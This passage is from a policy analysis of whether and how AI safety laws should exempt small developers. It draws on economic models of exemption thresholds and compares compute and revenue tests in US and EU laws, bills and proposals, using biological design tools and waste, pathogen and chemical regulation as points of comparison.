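Surprisingly, neither K nor k appears in this condition, although the formula is supposed to balance compliance costs against harm. For example, suppose a firm that produces 100 units earns $1,000 before compliance costs of $300, so it keeps $700. Suppose it could also earn $700 by shrinking to 40 units and escaping the rule. If it shrinks, society saves $300 in compliance costs but loses $300 in profit, so only the change in harm is left. If compliance costs rise, this firm will shrink, but a more productive firm will then be only just willing to comply, and its savings and losses will cancel in the same way. Compliance costs still matter indirectly, because they determine which firms are on the borderline and how many there are. Kaplow shows that these indirect effects can raise or lower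 the best exemption.

Kaplow also shows that too few firms may shrink to stay exempt, though economists usually regard such shrinking as pure waste. Suppose each unit the same firm makes does $2 of harm under regulation and $4 without it. The firm does $200 of harm if it stays at 100 units and complies, and $160 if it shrinks to 40 and does not. A slightly more productive firm, which would lose $5 by shrinking, will stay large even though shrinking would spare other people about $40 of harm, so too few firms shrink. If an unregulated unit does $8 of harm instead, shrinking raises the total from $200 to $320, and too many firms do it. Firms make the same choices in both cases because they ignore harm to others.

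In Kaplow's model, there should be no exemption when unregulated production is harmful enough, however expensive compliance is. Even a small exemption lets in tiny producers that the compliance cost, K, would have kept out, and their output does more damage than it is worth. Kaplow points to real cases in which harm has moved towards lightly regulated firms. One American study suggested that production had shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this had made the air dirtier.

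Kaplow also adds taxes to the model, which is useful for planning an AI risk tax alongside safety rules. If the government can tax exempt and regulated output at separate rates, each equal to the harm per unit, it can make the rule voluntary. A firm then adopts the safeguards whenever they cost less than the tax they save, and it produces the right amount either way. Taxing only exempt firms works less well. If the tax equaled the full harm they do, some would expand and accept regulation to avoid it, then pay nothing for the harm they still cause. So when only exempt output is taxed and some firms are regulated, the best tax is lower than the harm from exempt output.

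A lower tax for developers that adopt safeguards is attractive, but the government would have to know how much harm an AI model is likely to do with and without them, and few labs publish even a basic risk assessment. The firms in Kaplow's model also maximise profit, so its predictions about how developers shrink or expand might not hold for a university lab that gives its AI models away.

### A formula for raising revenue

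Tax economists have a simpler rule. Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, worked out where a government should set the turnover above which firms must register. Kanbur and Keen (2014), in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*, restate the rule for the simplest case, in which every firm is honest and none changes its size to avoid the tax. Let A be what it costs the government to administer one taxpayer, C what it costs the taxpayer to comply, and t the tax rate. Let δ be the value of a dollar of public money compared with a dollar in private hands. It has to be more than 1, or there would be no point in collecting the tax. The best threshold is then

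(δ × A + C) ÷ ((δ − 1) × t).

Covering a firm with a taxable base of z brings the government t × z − A, and each of those dollars is worth δ. The firm loses t × z + C. The formula gives the size at which the gain and the loss are equal. The tax return described earlier in this reference cost the taxpayer $4,000 and the revenue office $1,000. With those costs, a 10% tax and δ at 1.25, the threshold is $210,000. A firm of exactly that size owes $21,000. After the office's costs, the government has $20,000, worth $25,000 in public use, and the firm is $25,000 worse off. The threshold is close to the $200,000 that Brashares, Knittel and colleagues (2014) estimated for a 10% tax in the United States in *Calculating the Optimal Small Business Exemption Threshold for a U.S. Vat*.

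The result depends heavily on δ. If δ is 1.1 instead of 1.25, the threshold in the example rises from $210,000 to $510,000. Creedy (2016), in *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods*, applies the same approach to parcels entering New Zealand and stresses that no threshold is optimal without a value judgement. A tax office that wanted only to maximise its revenue after its own costs would ignore the taxpayer's $4,000 and set the threshold at A ÷ t, or $10,000.

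Kanbur and Keen also consider firms that cheat, and give two reasons this could favor a higher threshold. Some firms under-report their income, so the government loses less by exempting them. Others hide from the tax office altogether, and a higher threshold brings them back into legal, exempt business. These arguments make sense for revenue but do not carry over easily to safety, because a hidden dangerous model is no safer once its developer is legally exempt.

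The formula does not include harm, as one would expect in a rule for value-added tax. Kaplow remarks that studies of tax exemptions like this one mostly examine the economic losses that taxes cause instead. If covering a firm also prevents expected harm worth D a year, whatever the firm's size, the numerator becomes δ × A + C − D. In the example, δ × A + C is $5,250. Preventing $2,000 of harm per firm would lower the threshold from $210,000 to $130,000, and preventing $5,250 would lower it to zero. A legislature that copied its threshold from sales tax would be assuming that D is close to zero.

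### When harm does not grow with the developer

Bradford and Kaplow both assume that a firm's harm grows with its size. Bradford says that the benefits of nearly all regulation vary with firm size, and the examples are convincing: a minimum wage helps more people in a firm of a thousand than in a firm of five, and a filter on a closed factory has no benefit. Kaplow assumes constant harm per unit.

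Exempting small developers is reasonable for some AI models. If a company sells access to a cyber model through its own website and can cut off any customer, its revenue and the number of attackers using the model probably both rise with the number of customers. But anyone can copy a model with open weights at almost no cost, and the copies do not show up in the developer's sales, payroll or computing bill. The same weights would create about the same danger whether three graduate students or a large company published them.

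In Bradford's formula, this means that a rule has a fixed benefit as well as a fixed cost. Call the fixed benefit B. The law should now exempt firms smaller than

(F − B) ÷ (b − a).

With F at $50,000 and the other figures as before, a B of $20,000 lowers the threshold from 25,000 units to 15,000. If B is $50,000 or more, no firm is small enough to exempt. Bradford's proof that some exemption is always worthwhile, at least before counting the exemption's own costs, assumes that the smallest firms do almost no harm, but here they can do a great deal. Bradford comes close to this point in a footnote about lifts for disabled people. A lift usually does more good in a building that ten thousand people enter each day than in one that two people enter, but the smaller building could benefit more if both of those two people are disabled.

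If the harm comes from a published model that others copy, a developer that cuts its staff or revenue to stay exempt still releases the same model, but without safeguards. Shrinking then only increases harm, whereas Kaplow's case for letting firms shrink was that a smaller output might do less harm in total, even without regulation. Developers already below the threshold, however, could grow without doing more damage, which removes one of Kaplow's reasons for keeping the threshold low.

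For most published models, B is probably tiny because they have no plausible harmful use. The assumption that harm grows with size matters little for these models, and an ordinary exemption works well. But it fails badly for a small number of models, and a developer's size does not help identify them.

### How much risk justifies the cost

If size is a poor guide to risk, a legislature can compare the cost of compliance directly with the harm it prevents. As a made-up example, suppose complying with a safety rule costs a developer $150,000 a year and halves the yearly chance that its model causes a $100 billion loss. If that chance is p without the rule, the rule prevents an expected p × $50 billion of harm a year, which is more than the cost of compliance when p is greater than 3 in a million.

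The developer's size matters in this calculation only if it changes the cost of complying or the likely harm. Otherwise, a lab with six staff should be covered if its model adds a risk of 10 in a million, even though a company with six thousand should be exempt if its model adds a risk of 1 in a million.

The break-even risk depends on how large the loss would be and how well the rule works. The table gives this risk in chances per million per year, again assuming that compliance costs $150,000.

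| The rule reduces the risk by | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 150 | 15 |

In the bottom row, the rule produces paperwork but little safety, so only a far more dangerous model would justify it. A rule that takes effect only after a lab has published a model's weights might belong in that row, because nobody can recall them. The calculation also has to count only the risk that the model adds beyond what attackers could do with other models.

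If the lab would drop the project instead of paying, all of the model's risk is removed, and the cost is whatever the model was worth to everyone. For the model worth $60,000, the break-even risk is 0.6 in a million. For the one whose use by other researchers would have been worth $5 million, it is about 50 in a million. Rules that lead labs to abandon useful open models therefore need much stronger evidence of danger than rules that labs can afford to follow.

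Nobody can measure a risk of 3 in a million for a single biological tool, and two careful experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Estimating the risk from a whole class of tools may be a little easier. Earlier, a rough extrapolation from RAND's ratings suggested that about 80 of the 1,131 tools RAND collected might deserve a red rating. If those 80 together add a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of a $100 billion loss, and the others add almost nothing, a rule that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. Applying the rule to all 1,131 tools would cost about $170 million, more than the harm it would prevent, while applying it only to the 80 would cost $12 million plus the cost of finding them.

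On these figures, the average risk across all the tools is less than 1 in a million, so a legislature that looked only at the average would exempt everyone and leave the $50 million of harm in place. Covering everyone would be even worse. Only a rule that distinguishes between the tools gives a good result. If the total risk were 1 in 100, covering all the tools would be worth the money, though covering only the 80 would still be far cheaper. If it were 1 in 10,000, even covering only the 80 would cost more than it was worth. Disagreement about exemptions is therefore largely about the total risk, for which there is very little evidence.

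The calculation also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. Many people would pay more than $100 million to eliminate that chance, and if a legislature agreed with them, its break-even risk would be lower.

### Developers that could not pay for the damage

The threat of a lawsuit gives small developers little reason to be careful. Kaplow notes that fines and lawsuits may do little to deter small firms, because they often have too little money to pay and less of a reputation to lose. This weakens an argument that defenders of exemptions might make, that victims can still sue an exempt developer if its model causes a disaster.

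If a lab with $2 million in assets has a model that adds a 10-in-a-million annual risk of a $100 billion loss, the expected harm is $1 million a year. But the lab can lose at most $2 million, so its own expected loss from a lawsuit is only $20 a year. Spending $150,000 to halve the risk would save it $10. A company that could pay the full $100 billion would save $500,000 by taking the same precaution, and would take it. At this level of risk, a developer would need to have at least $30 billion to lose before the threat of a lawsuit alone made the precaution worthwhile. Very few companies have that much, so liability is also too weak for most medium-sized developers.

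It matters whether the law holds a university responsible or only its lab, because a university can usually pay more than a start-up and may care more about its reputation. But even a university with $5 billion would save only $25,000 a year by paying for the $150,000 precaution.

A corrective tax partly solves this problem because the developer pays it before anything goes wrong. A tax equal to the expected harm would charge the lab $1 million a year, which would be a heavy burden but affordable. If the government halved the tax for labs that took the precaution, the lab would save $500,000 in tax by spending $150,000. A safety rule can achieve the same result by requiring the precaution. If the lab is exempt from both, it faces only the threat of a lawsuit, which gives it an incentive worth about $10 a year to be careful.

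Limited liability may also attract harmful work to small firms. Kaplow cites a study by Ringleb and Wiggins that found a large increase in small companies in hazardous industries where firms could be sued. A large developer might similarly prefer to have a small, separate company publish a risky model. Economists commonly justify regulation on the grounds that some firms could not pay for the harm they cause, and Kaplow finds it ironic that lawmakers often exempt these same firms.

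## Choosing what the exemption measures: revenue, spending, compute or danger

A developer can be small in revenue, staff, research spending or training computation, and each measure exempts a different set of developers. An investor-funded startup may have a $200 million research budget and no customers. A university lab is small by all of these measures, as long as the law applies them to the lab rather than the whole university.

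Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) for the state's governor. The report divides thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer (such as headcount), the resources used to build the model (such as training computation), the model itself (such as its score on a test) and the model's effect in the world (such as the number of commercial users). It compares them by how early a regulator could know the quantity, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders could verify it.

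The group thought general measures of a developer's size were mostly undesirable for AI. A company with few employees can build a very capable model, and a huge employer may build none. Among measures of cost, the group found computation the most attractive, but preferred to combine it with other measures. It thought measures of danger and of actual impact were promising for safety rules, though they had practical problems.

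### What each measure is good for

Revenue is the easiest measure to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities. It also gives a fair idea of whether a developer can afford to comply. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a lab earns nothing from a model it gives away, even if the model is dangerous.

The definition of revenue matters too. California counts all of a company's revenue and that of its affiliates, according to Gluck in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. This makes it harder for a large developer to avoid the law by releasing a risky model through a small separate company. In June, Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, published a framework that would count only revenue from AI. This would spare a supermarket chain that trains a model to forecast demand, but it would also require deciding how much of a search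 engine's advertising income comes from AI.

A spending threshold can cover a startup that has rich investors but no customers. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, proposes that rules for frontier AI should depend mainly on the company rather than the model. For example, the rules might apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computation passed a certain amount. This would cover a company that trained many mid-sized models but no enormous one. It would miss a dangerous model made cheaply by a company that spent less than that amount, a problem outside the essay's scope.

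Spending is harder to audit than revenue because a company has to decide which salaries and chips count as AI spending. The leading US federal bill, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts spending on training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. Because security and evaluation count, a developer that spends more on safety moves closer to the $1 billion threshold. This creates a perverse incentive, though surely a tiny one relative to a threshold that large.

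Before training begins, developers know roughly how much computation it will use, so a regulator can apply a compute threshold early. Outsiders can check the figure to some extent using cloud bills and chip records. But the link between training computation and ability was never strong for biological models, and it has weakened for general-purpose models because they can gain ability after training from better tools or more time to reason about each question. Neither adds to their training computation.

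A count of users or downloads measures how far a model has spread, which is more relevant to some harms. It works well for a service on a company's own website, but for open weights the count comes too late and leaves out the copies that users pass on.

Safety rules are meant to limit danger, but danger is harder to measure than revenue, spending or compute. A lab may not know what its model can do until it has finished training, when it has spent the money and may be a week from publication. Tests are expensive, experts disagree about the results, and a developer that wants to stay exempt has a reason to test badly. Halstead warned that testing some biological tools thoroughly could itself be dangerous.

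As a proxy for danger, a regulator could ask whether a model predicts how viruses escape immunity, or whether its training data included viruses that infect people. A lab can answer both questions in minutes. The answers would flag some harmless vaccine research and miss any danger that nobody thought to ask about, but they would indicate the risk of misuse better than the lab's revenue does.

### The tests in current laws and bills

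American laws on frontier AI mostly use training compute to decide which developers they cover, and then money to decide how much those developers have to do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Gluck finds their scope nearly identical. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases the model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Only "large" developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also write and follow a full plan for managing catastrophic risks.

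According to Gluck's summary, California's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A company with a frontier model but little revenue therefore has duties in California but would not face these penalties for ignoring them. New York also exempts universities to the extent that they do academic research. Illinois passed a frontier model bill in 2026 too, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors group this law, SB 315, with the California and New York laws as closely related.

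The FRONTIER Act would put a federal system in their place. Six House members from both parties introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As introduced, the bill starts at 10^26 FLOP. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its three levels of duty. Every frontier developer must report on its models and on serious incidents. Large ones must also publish a risk plan and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones must also have a licensed outside body continuously assess whether their precautions are good enough.

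The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest model rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", whatever the developer's revenue or spending. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can try to rebut this presumption with evidence that the model isn't capable enough to pose such a risk. The European Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below that threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and its number of business users, which is the closest any of these laws comes to a hazard test.

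| Law or proposal | Models it can reach | Training computation | Test of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | General-purpose | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue a year, for heavier duties only |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | General-purpose | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years, for heavier duties; over $5 billion and at least $10 billion for the heaviest |
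| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Any | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending a year, for any duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | General-purpose | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked | Any | Over 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biology | None |

A test that requires high revenue as well as another condition can exempt a lab from the stricter duties simply because it has no sales. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and spends $2 billion a year of investors' money on research, but sells nothing. Anthropic's framework would cover it, because high spending is enough without revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, the lab would have only the basic duties, because it fails the revenue half of the test for large developers. California's law would treat it the same way. A lab that builds a very powerful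 model purely for its own use could stay in this position for years.

The laws also differ in how easily officials can change the thresholds. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature, while New York lets its regulator make rules. Anthropic suggests reviewing the criteria at least once a year. The FRONTIER Act requires the regulator to set thresholds that include developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, and to account for more efficient algorithms and hardware. But the regulator can only raise the thresholds. If better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to train, the compute threshold should be lowered, which only Congress could do.

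All the American laws and bills in the table define catastrophe in concrete terms or borrow a definition that does. California defines it as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in damage. This definition sets out what covered developers should guard against, but it does not affect who is covered. A six-person lab whose model could plausibly help kill thousands has no duties under California's law.

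### The model that every current line misses

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of any size to report to the government on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

ESM3 was one model above that line. EvolutionaryScale, then a startup founded by former Meta researchers, announced it in June 2024. The model works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins together, and the company used it to design a glowing protein quite unlike any known one. Training the largest version took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times the old biological threshold.

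Nobody has shown that ESM3 is dangerous, and its developer left viral sequences and some other worrying data out of the smaller version whose weights it published. ESM3 is a useful test case because it is among the largest biological models but still falls outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

ESM3's training used about a ninth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the kind of model matters first under the AI Act. These rules apply only to models that show significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 give a rough test, which counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. ESM3 is well over that compute threshold but fails the other condition because it generates proteins. The Commission's examples of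 models that are big enough but too narrow include ones that play games or model the weather.

Lowering the EU's systemic-risk threshold to 10^24 FLOP would therefore not bring ESM3 under the rules. The Commission could not designate it either, because it can designate only general-purpose models. A lawyer could argue that ESM3 is general-purpose because it does many distinct tasks within biology, and the Commission's test is only indicative, but the examples suggest that it would not qualify. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices, do not list protein design either.

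The American laws have the same gap. The FRONTIER Act defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and the state laws use almost the same words. A biological design tool would not meet this definition even if its developer trained it with 10^27 FLOP. The scope recommended in Anthropic's framework has no such condition, so it would cover a large enough biological model from a rich enough company. However, no biological tool in Epoch AI's database comes near 10^25 FLOP.

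The old threshold of 10^23 fit biology only slightly better. It would have covered the few most expensive models, which came from well-funded groups, and missed nearly all the others, including purpose-built tools that may be better at a particular dangerous task. A developer could also have disputed whether its data was "primarily" biological, especially if it mixed in a lot of scientific text. Still, the order required only reports, so including a harmless model placed little burden on its developer, and the threshold could be much cruder than one that triggers an audit.

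### Anthropic, David Sacks and the 10^25 line

One recent dispute over thresholds is about general-purpose models. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer only if its models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies this would cover.

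David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the compute threshold. A draft bill based on Anthropic's ideas leaked from Capitol Hill in October 2026, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the argument he made on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. The argument is that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, so the rules would reach developers of less capable systems. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily than startups and might gain an advantage.

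The argument about fixed costs is sound, and Bradford's evidence supports it. But the objection, as EconoTimes reports it, leaves out the financial test. A startup that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, earned $40 million a year and spent $150 million on research would exceed the compute threshold but fall far below both financial thresholds, so it would owe nothing under the June framework.

The leaked draft would regulate that startup, which the framework would exempt. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft keeps a $500 million revenue test alongside the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but sorts developers into two tiers. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is a "frontier developer", whatever its revenue. The revenue test therefore seems to decide only who belongs in the upper tier, much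 as it does in California. The startup would presumably have lighter duties than developers in that tier.

The draft does not name Anthropic, and Rijo treats its origin as unconfirmed, but *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes confirmation from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language and said the company had shared it with a few congressional offices. However, the draft does not follow the framework very closely on who counts as a frontier developer. Sacks's complaint has some force against the draft but is weak against the framework.

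The force of Sacks's point depends on what a run of 10^25 FLOP costs. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 2.8 million hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, the run would cost a little over $8 million, or perhaps $20 million after allowing for idle chips and failed attempts. Many startups could raise that. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same run will cost about $5 million in four years, so Sacks's "eventually" is reasonable unless somebody raises the threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, where the FRONTIER Act begins, a run would cost around $200 million today, and few companies that can pay that have a strong claim to be treated as small developers.

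Fine-tuning could bring in more firms. According to Rijo, the draft counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A startup that spends $5,000 adapting an open-weight model might then have a model above 10^25 FLOP, even though someone else did nearly all of the computation. It is unclear whether the startup has "trained" that model in the legal sense. The FRONTIER Act counts computation in a similar way but sets a higher threshold. The EU's guidelines are clearer. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. Nearly every startup that fine-tunes falls below that threshold, including one that turns an ordinary coding model into a strong tool for breaking into computers.

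Sacks's comparison with the leading models also has a weakness, because a model's danger depends on what it can do and what else attackers can get, and its distance from the frontier doesn't show either. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is well behind the best, but it is much better than one trained with the same amount three years ago. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, after three years 10^25 FLOP can do what once took 2.7 × 10^26.

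Anthropic has raised its proposed financial threshold. Its earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested, as examples, thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. It also listed performance on evaluations among the criteria that could identify a frontier model. The proposal said it aimed to avoid burdening startups and small developers whose models posed little national security or catastrophic risk. That aim doesn't justify exempting a small developer with a high-risk model.

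Anthropic partly concedes this in its June framework, writing that the computation needed to train dangerous models may fall over time and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Waiting is defensible for general-purpose models, since the most dangerous ones still come from the companies the framework covers. But biological design tools may already be dangerous at low levels of computation. Biological weapons are among the framework's four categories of risk, yet its developer rules do not cover any tool built with less than 10^25 FLOP. For threats from sources these rules don't cover, Anthropic relies on the second part of the framework, which proposes public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from "wherever the capability originates".

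Safety advocates attacked the leaked draft for the opposite reason to Sacks. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would struggle to block a dangerous model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set its own standards. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

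The wording of a federal override of state law could matter more to small developers of dangerous models than the 10^25 threshold. Suppose a federal law covers only large general-purpose models but stops states from requiring safety reports or evaluations from any AI developer. A state could then do little about a biological tool that the federal law doesn't cover, and the tool's developer would be exempt at both levels. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the FRONTIER Act's override as limited to the catastrophic risks of frontier AI. A state law aimed at narrow biological tools would have a better chance of surviving an override of that kind.

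### Six developers under four rules

The table below applies four rules to six invented developers. The first rule is the test in Anthropic's June framework, which covers a developer only if it meets both the computation threshold and the financial one. The second covers a developer that meets either threshold. The third covers any developer that used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, whatever its finances. The fourth is a hazard test, which covers any developer whose model adds more than a 3-in-a-million yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. That is the break-even risk worked out earlier for a rule that costs $150,000 and halves the danger. For now, we assume the regulator knows the true risk. Only the frontier company spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

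| Developer and model | Training FLOP | AI revenue | Dangerous? | Both required | Either sufficient | Compute alone | Hazard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company, general-purpose model | 10^27 | $20 billion | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Startup, customer-service chatbot | 3 × 10^25 | $40 million | No | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Advertising firm, model that picks adverts | 10^23 | $2 billion | No | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
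| University lab, model of how viruses escape immunity | 10^21 | None | Yes | **Missed** | **Missed** | **Missed** | Covered |
| University lab, model of how drugs dissolve | 10^21 | None | No | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Cyber startup, fine-tuned model that finds and exploits flaws | 10^22 of its own | $3 million | Yes | **Missed** | **Missed** | **Missed** | Covered |

Changing "and" to "or" triples the number of developers covered, but both additions are harmless, and the university's virus model and the cyber startup are still not covered. Dropping the financial test and using compute alone adds only the chatbot and misses the same two dangerous models. Sacks and Anthropic are in effect arguing over the second row of the table. The outcome would matter a good deal for the chatbot startup, but it would not change the treatment of the two dangerous models, which every test of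 size misses.

Whether the cyber startup is over the compute line depends on how the law counts fine-tuning. If the startup built on an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the law adds this to the startup's own 10^22, it is over the line, and the second and third rules would cover it. They would also cover every dentist's booking assistant built on the same model. The first rule would still miss the startup, because it earns only $3 million.

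No size threshold could cover the virus model without also covering the one that predicts how drugs dissolve, because the two labs use the same amount of computation and have the same revenue. Only a rule based on what the models do can separate them. Several environmental laws take this approach to chemicals by setting lower quantity limits for the most dangerous ones.

A real hazard test would make mistakes. Under the earlier assumptions, about 80 of the 1,131 biological tools are dangerous, and together they carry a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. If a quick screening recognises 80% of the dangerous tools and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, it flags 64 dangerous tools and about 105 harmless ones, and misses 16 dangerous ones. Applying the $150,000 safety rule to all 169 flagged tools costs about $25 million. If the danger is spread evenly over the 80 tools, halving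 it for the 64 that are flagged prevents about $40 million of expected harm.

This is better than covering all the tools or exempting them all. But the gain of about $15 million has to pay for screening all 1,131 tools, which leaves at most about $13,000 for each. That would cover a questionnaire and a day or two of an expert's time, but not laboratory work or a thorough attempt to make the model produce something dangerous.

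The result depends on how often the screening wrongly flags harmless tools. At a rate of 20%, the rule would apply to about 274 tools and cost $41 million, slightly more than the harm it prevented, even if the screening were free. A legislature could first require something cheaper of flagged developers, such as a conversation with a specialist before publication, and require the $150,000 precautions only for tools that still looked dangerous afterwards.

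## Lowering the threshold for more dangerous work: rules on waste, chemicals and pathogens

Regulators of waste and pathogens have long dealt with small sites that hold very dangerous materials. They usually exempt small quantities but set a much lower limit for the worst hazards, and for some hazards the limit is zero. The limits depend on how much of the hazard a site produces or holds, so a tiny firm can have the same duties as a huge one.

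### One kilogram instead of a hundred

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sorts sites that produce hazardous waste into three classes by how much they produce each month. Acutely hazardous waste, roughly waste that can kill in small doses, has its own limit.

| Class of site | Ordinary hazardous waste per month | Acutely hazardous waste per month |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | Up to 100 kg | Up to 1 kg |
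| Small | Over 100 kg but under 1,000 kg | Up to 1 kg |
| Large | 1,000 kg or more | Over 1 kg |

A very small site has few duties and does not need an EPA identification number. It must still identify all its hazardous waste, make sure the waste goes to somebody authorised to handle it, and never accumulate more than 1,000 kg. The exemption depends on the duty to identify waste, because a site that doesn't know what is in its drums can't tell which limit applies.

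The EPA explains that the two smaller classes share the 1 kg limit for acute waste. A site that produces 2 kg of acute waste a month, and nothing else, therefore skips the middle class and joins the large class, along with factories that produce many tonnes of ordinary waste. The threshold for the heaviest duties is a thousand times lower for acute waste than for ordinary waste.

President Biden's revoked executive order on AI used the same ratio to set a lower reporting threshold for biological models. But a lower limit for a more dangerous category works well only if larger quantities within that category are more dangerous, which holds better for waste than for biological models. A kilogram of a given poison contains ten times as many lethal doses as 100 grams, so a low enough weight limit exempts only amounts that can do limited harm. The danger of a biological model does not rise with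 its training compute in this way, so a compute threshold low enough to cover the dangerous models would also cover many harmless ones.

### Some toxin, but no live pathogens

The US select agent programme controls pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. Its rules apply to any organisation that holds these pathogens or toxins, including federal agencies, universities and sole traders. Small university labs get no exemption for their size, although the rules may prevent some of their research.

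The programme does exclude small amounts of some toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Permissible Toxin Amounts* sets limits of 1,000 milligrams for abrin, a plant poison, but only 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxins. The limit applies to each principal investigator, the scientist who directs a project. According to the programme's *Select Toxin Guidance*, an institution need not register as long as each of its investigators stays within the limit. Thirty investigators at one university could therefore hold thirty times the limit without the university having to register. Lawmakers have to decide whether AI thresholds should apply to each lab or to the whole university, and for small amounts of toxin this programme in effect applies them to each lab.

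There is no such allowance for live pathogens, probably because they reproduce. A lab could grow a large stock from a single vial, so the amount it holds today is a poor measure of the danger. The programme also regulates any amount of DNA or RNA that encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin and can be used to produce it. A lab that has inactivated its material can ask for an exclusion, but under the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations, it has to send a written request with supporting scientific information. The lab therefore has to show that the material is harmless, however little it holds.

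A model with open weights is more like a live pathogen than a toxin, since one copy is enough to make any number of others. An exemption for light use might make sense for a model that a company runs only on its own servers, which is more like a toxin because the company can limit how much each customer uses it.

A threshold of zero is practical only if the rule applies to few things. The select agent programme covers only listed pathogens and toxins, which most biology labs never handle. An AI rule that covered dangerous models from developers of any size would have to be similarly narrow.

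### The explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser store in the small city of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, could not determine what started the fire (*West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion*, 2016).

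The West Fertilizer Company was a small business by most measures. One family owned it, it sold mostly to farmers, and it manufactured nothing. Its property insurance covered all its buildings and equipment up to a limit of about $4.45 million. Its liability insurance would pay at most $1 million for injuries and damage to other people's property. The explosion caused insured losses of about $230 million.

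The company posed the same problem as small AI developers, because it could cause far more damage than it could pay for. Insurance did little to solve this. The company's first insurer inspected the site every year and found faults such as corroded wiring, but it did not focus on the ammonium nitrate. It dropped the company at the end of 2009 for ignoring its safety recommendations, and another insurer took over. A lawyer for the second insurer told the Board that a $1 million policy did not call for much inspection. An insurer that can lose only $1 million has little reason to spend money preventing a $230 million accident.

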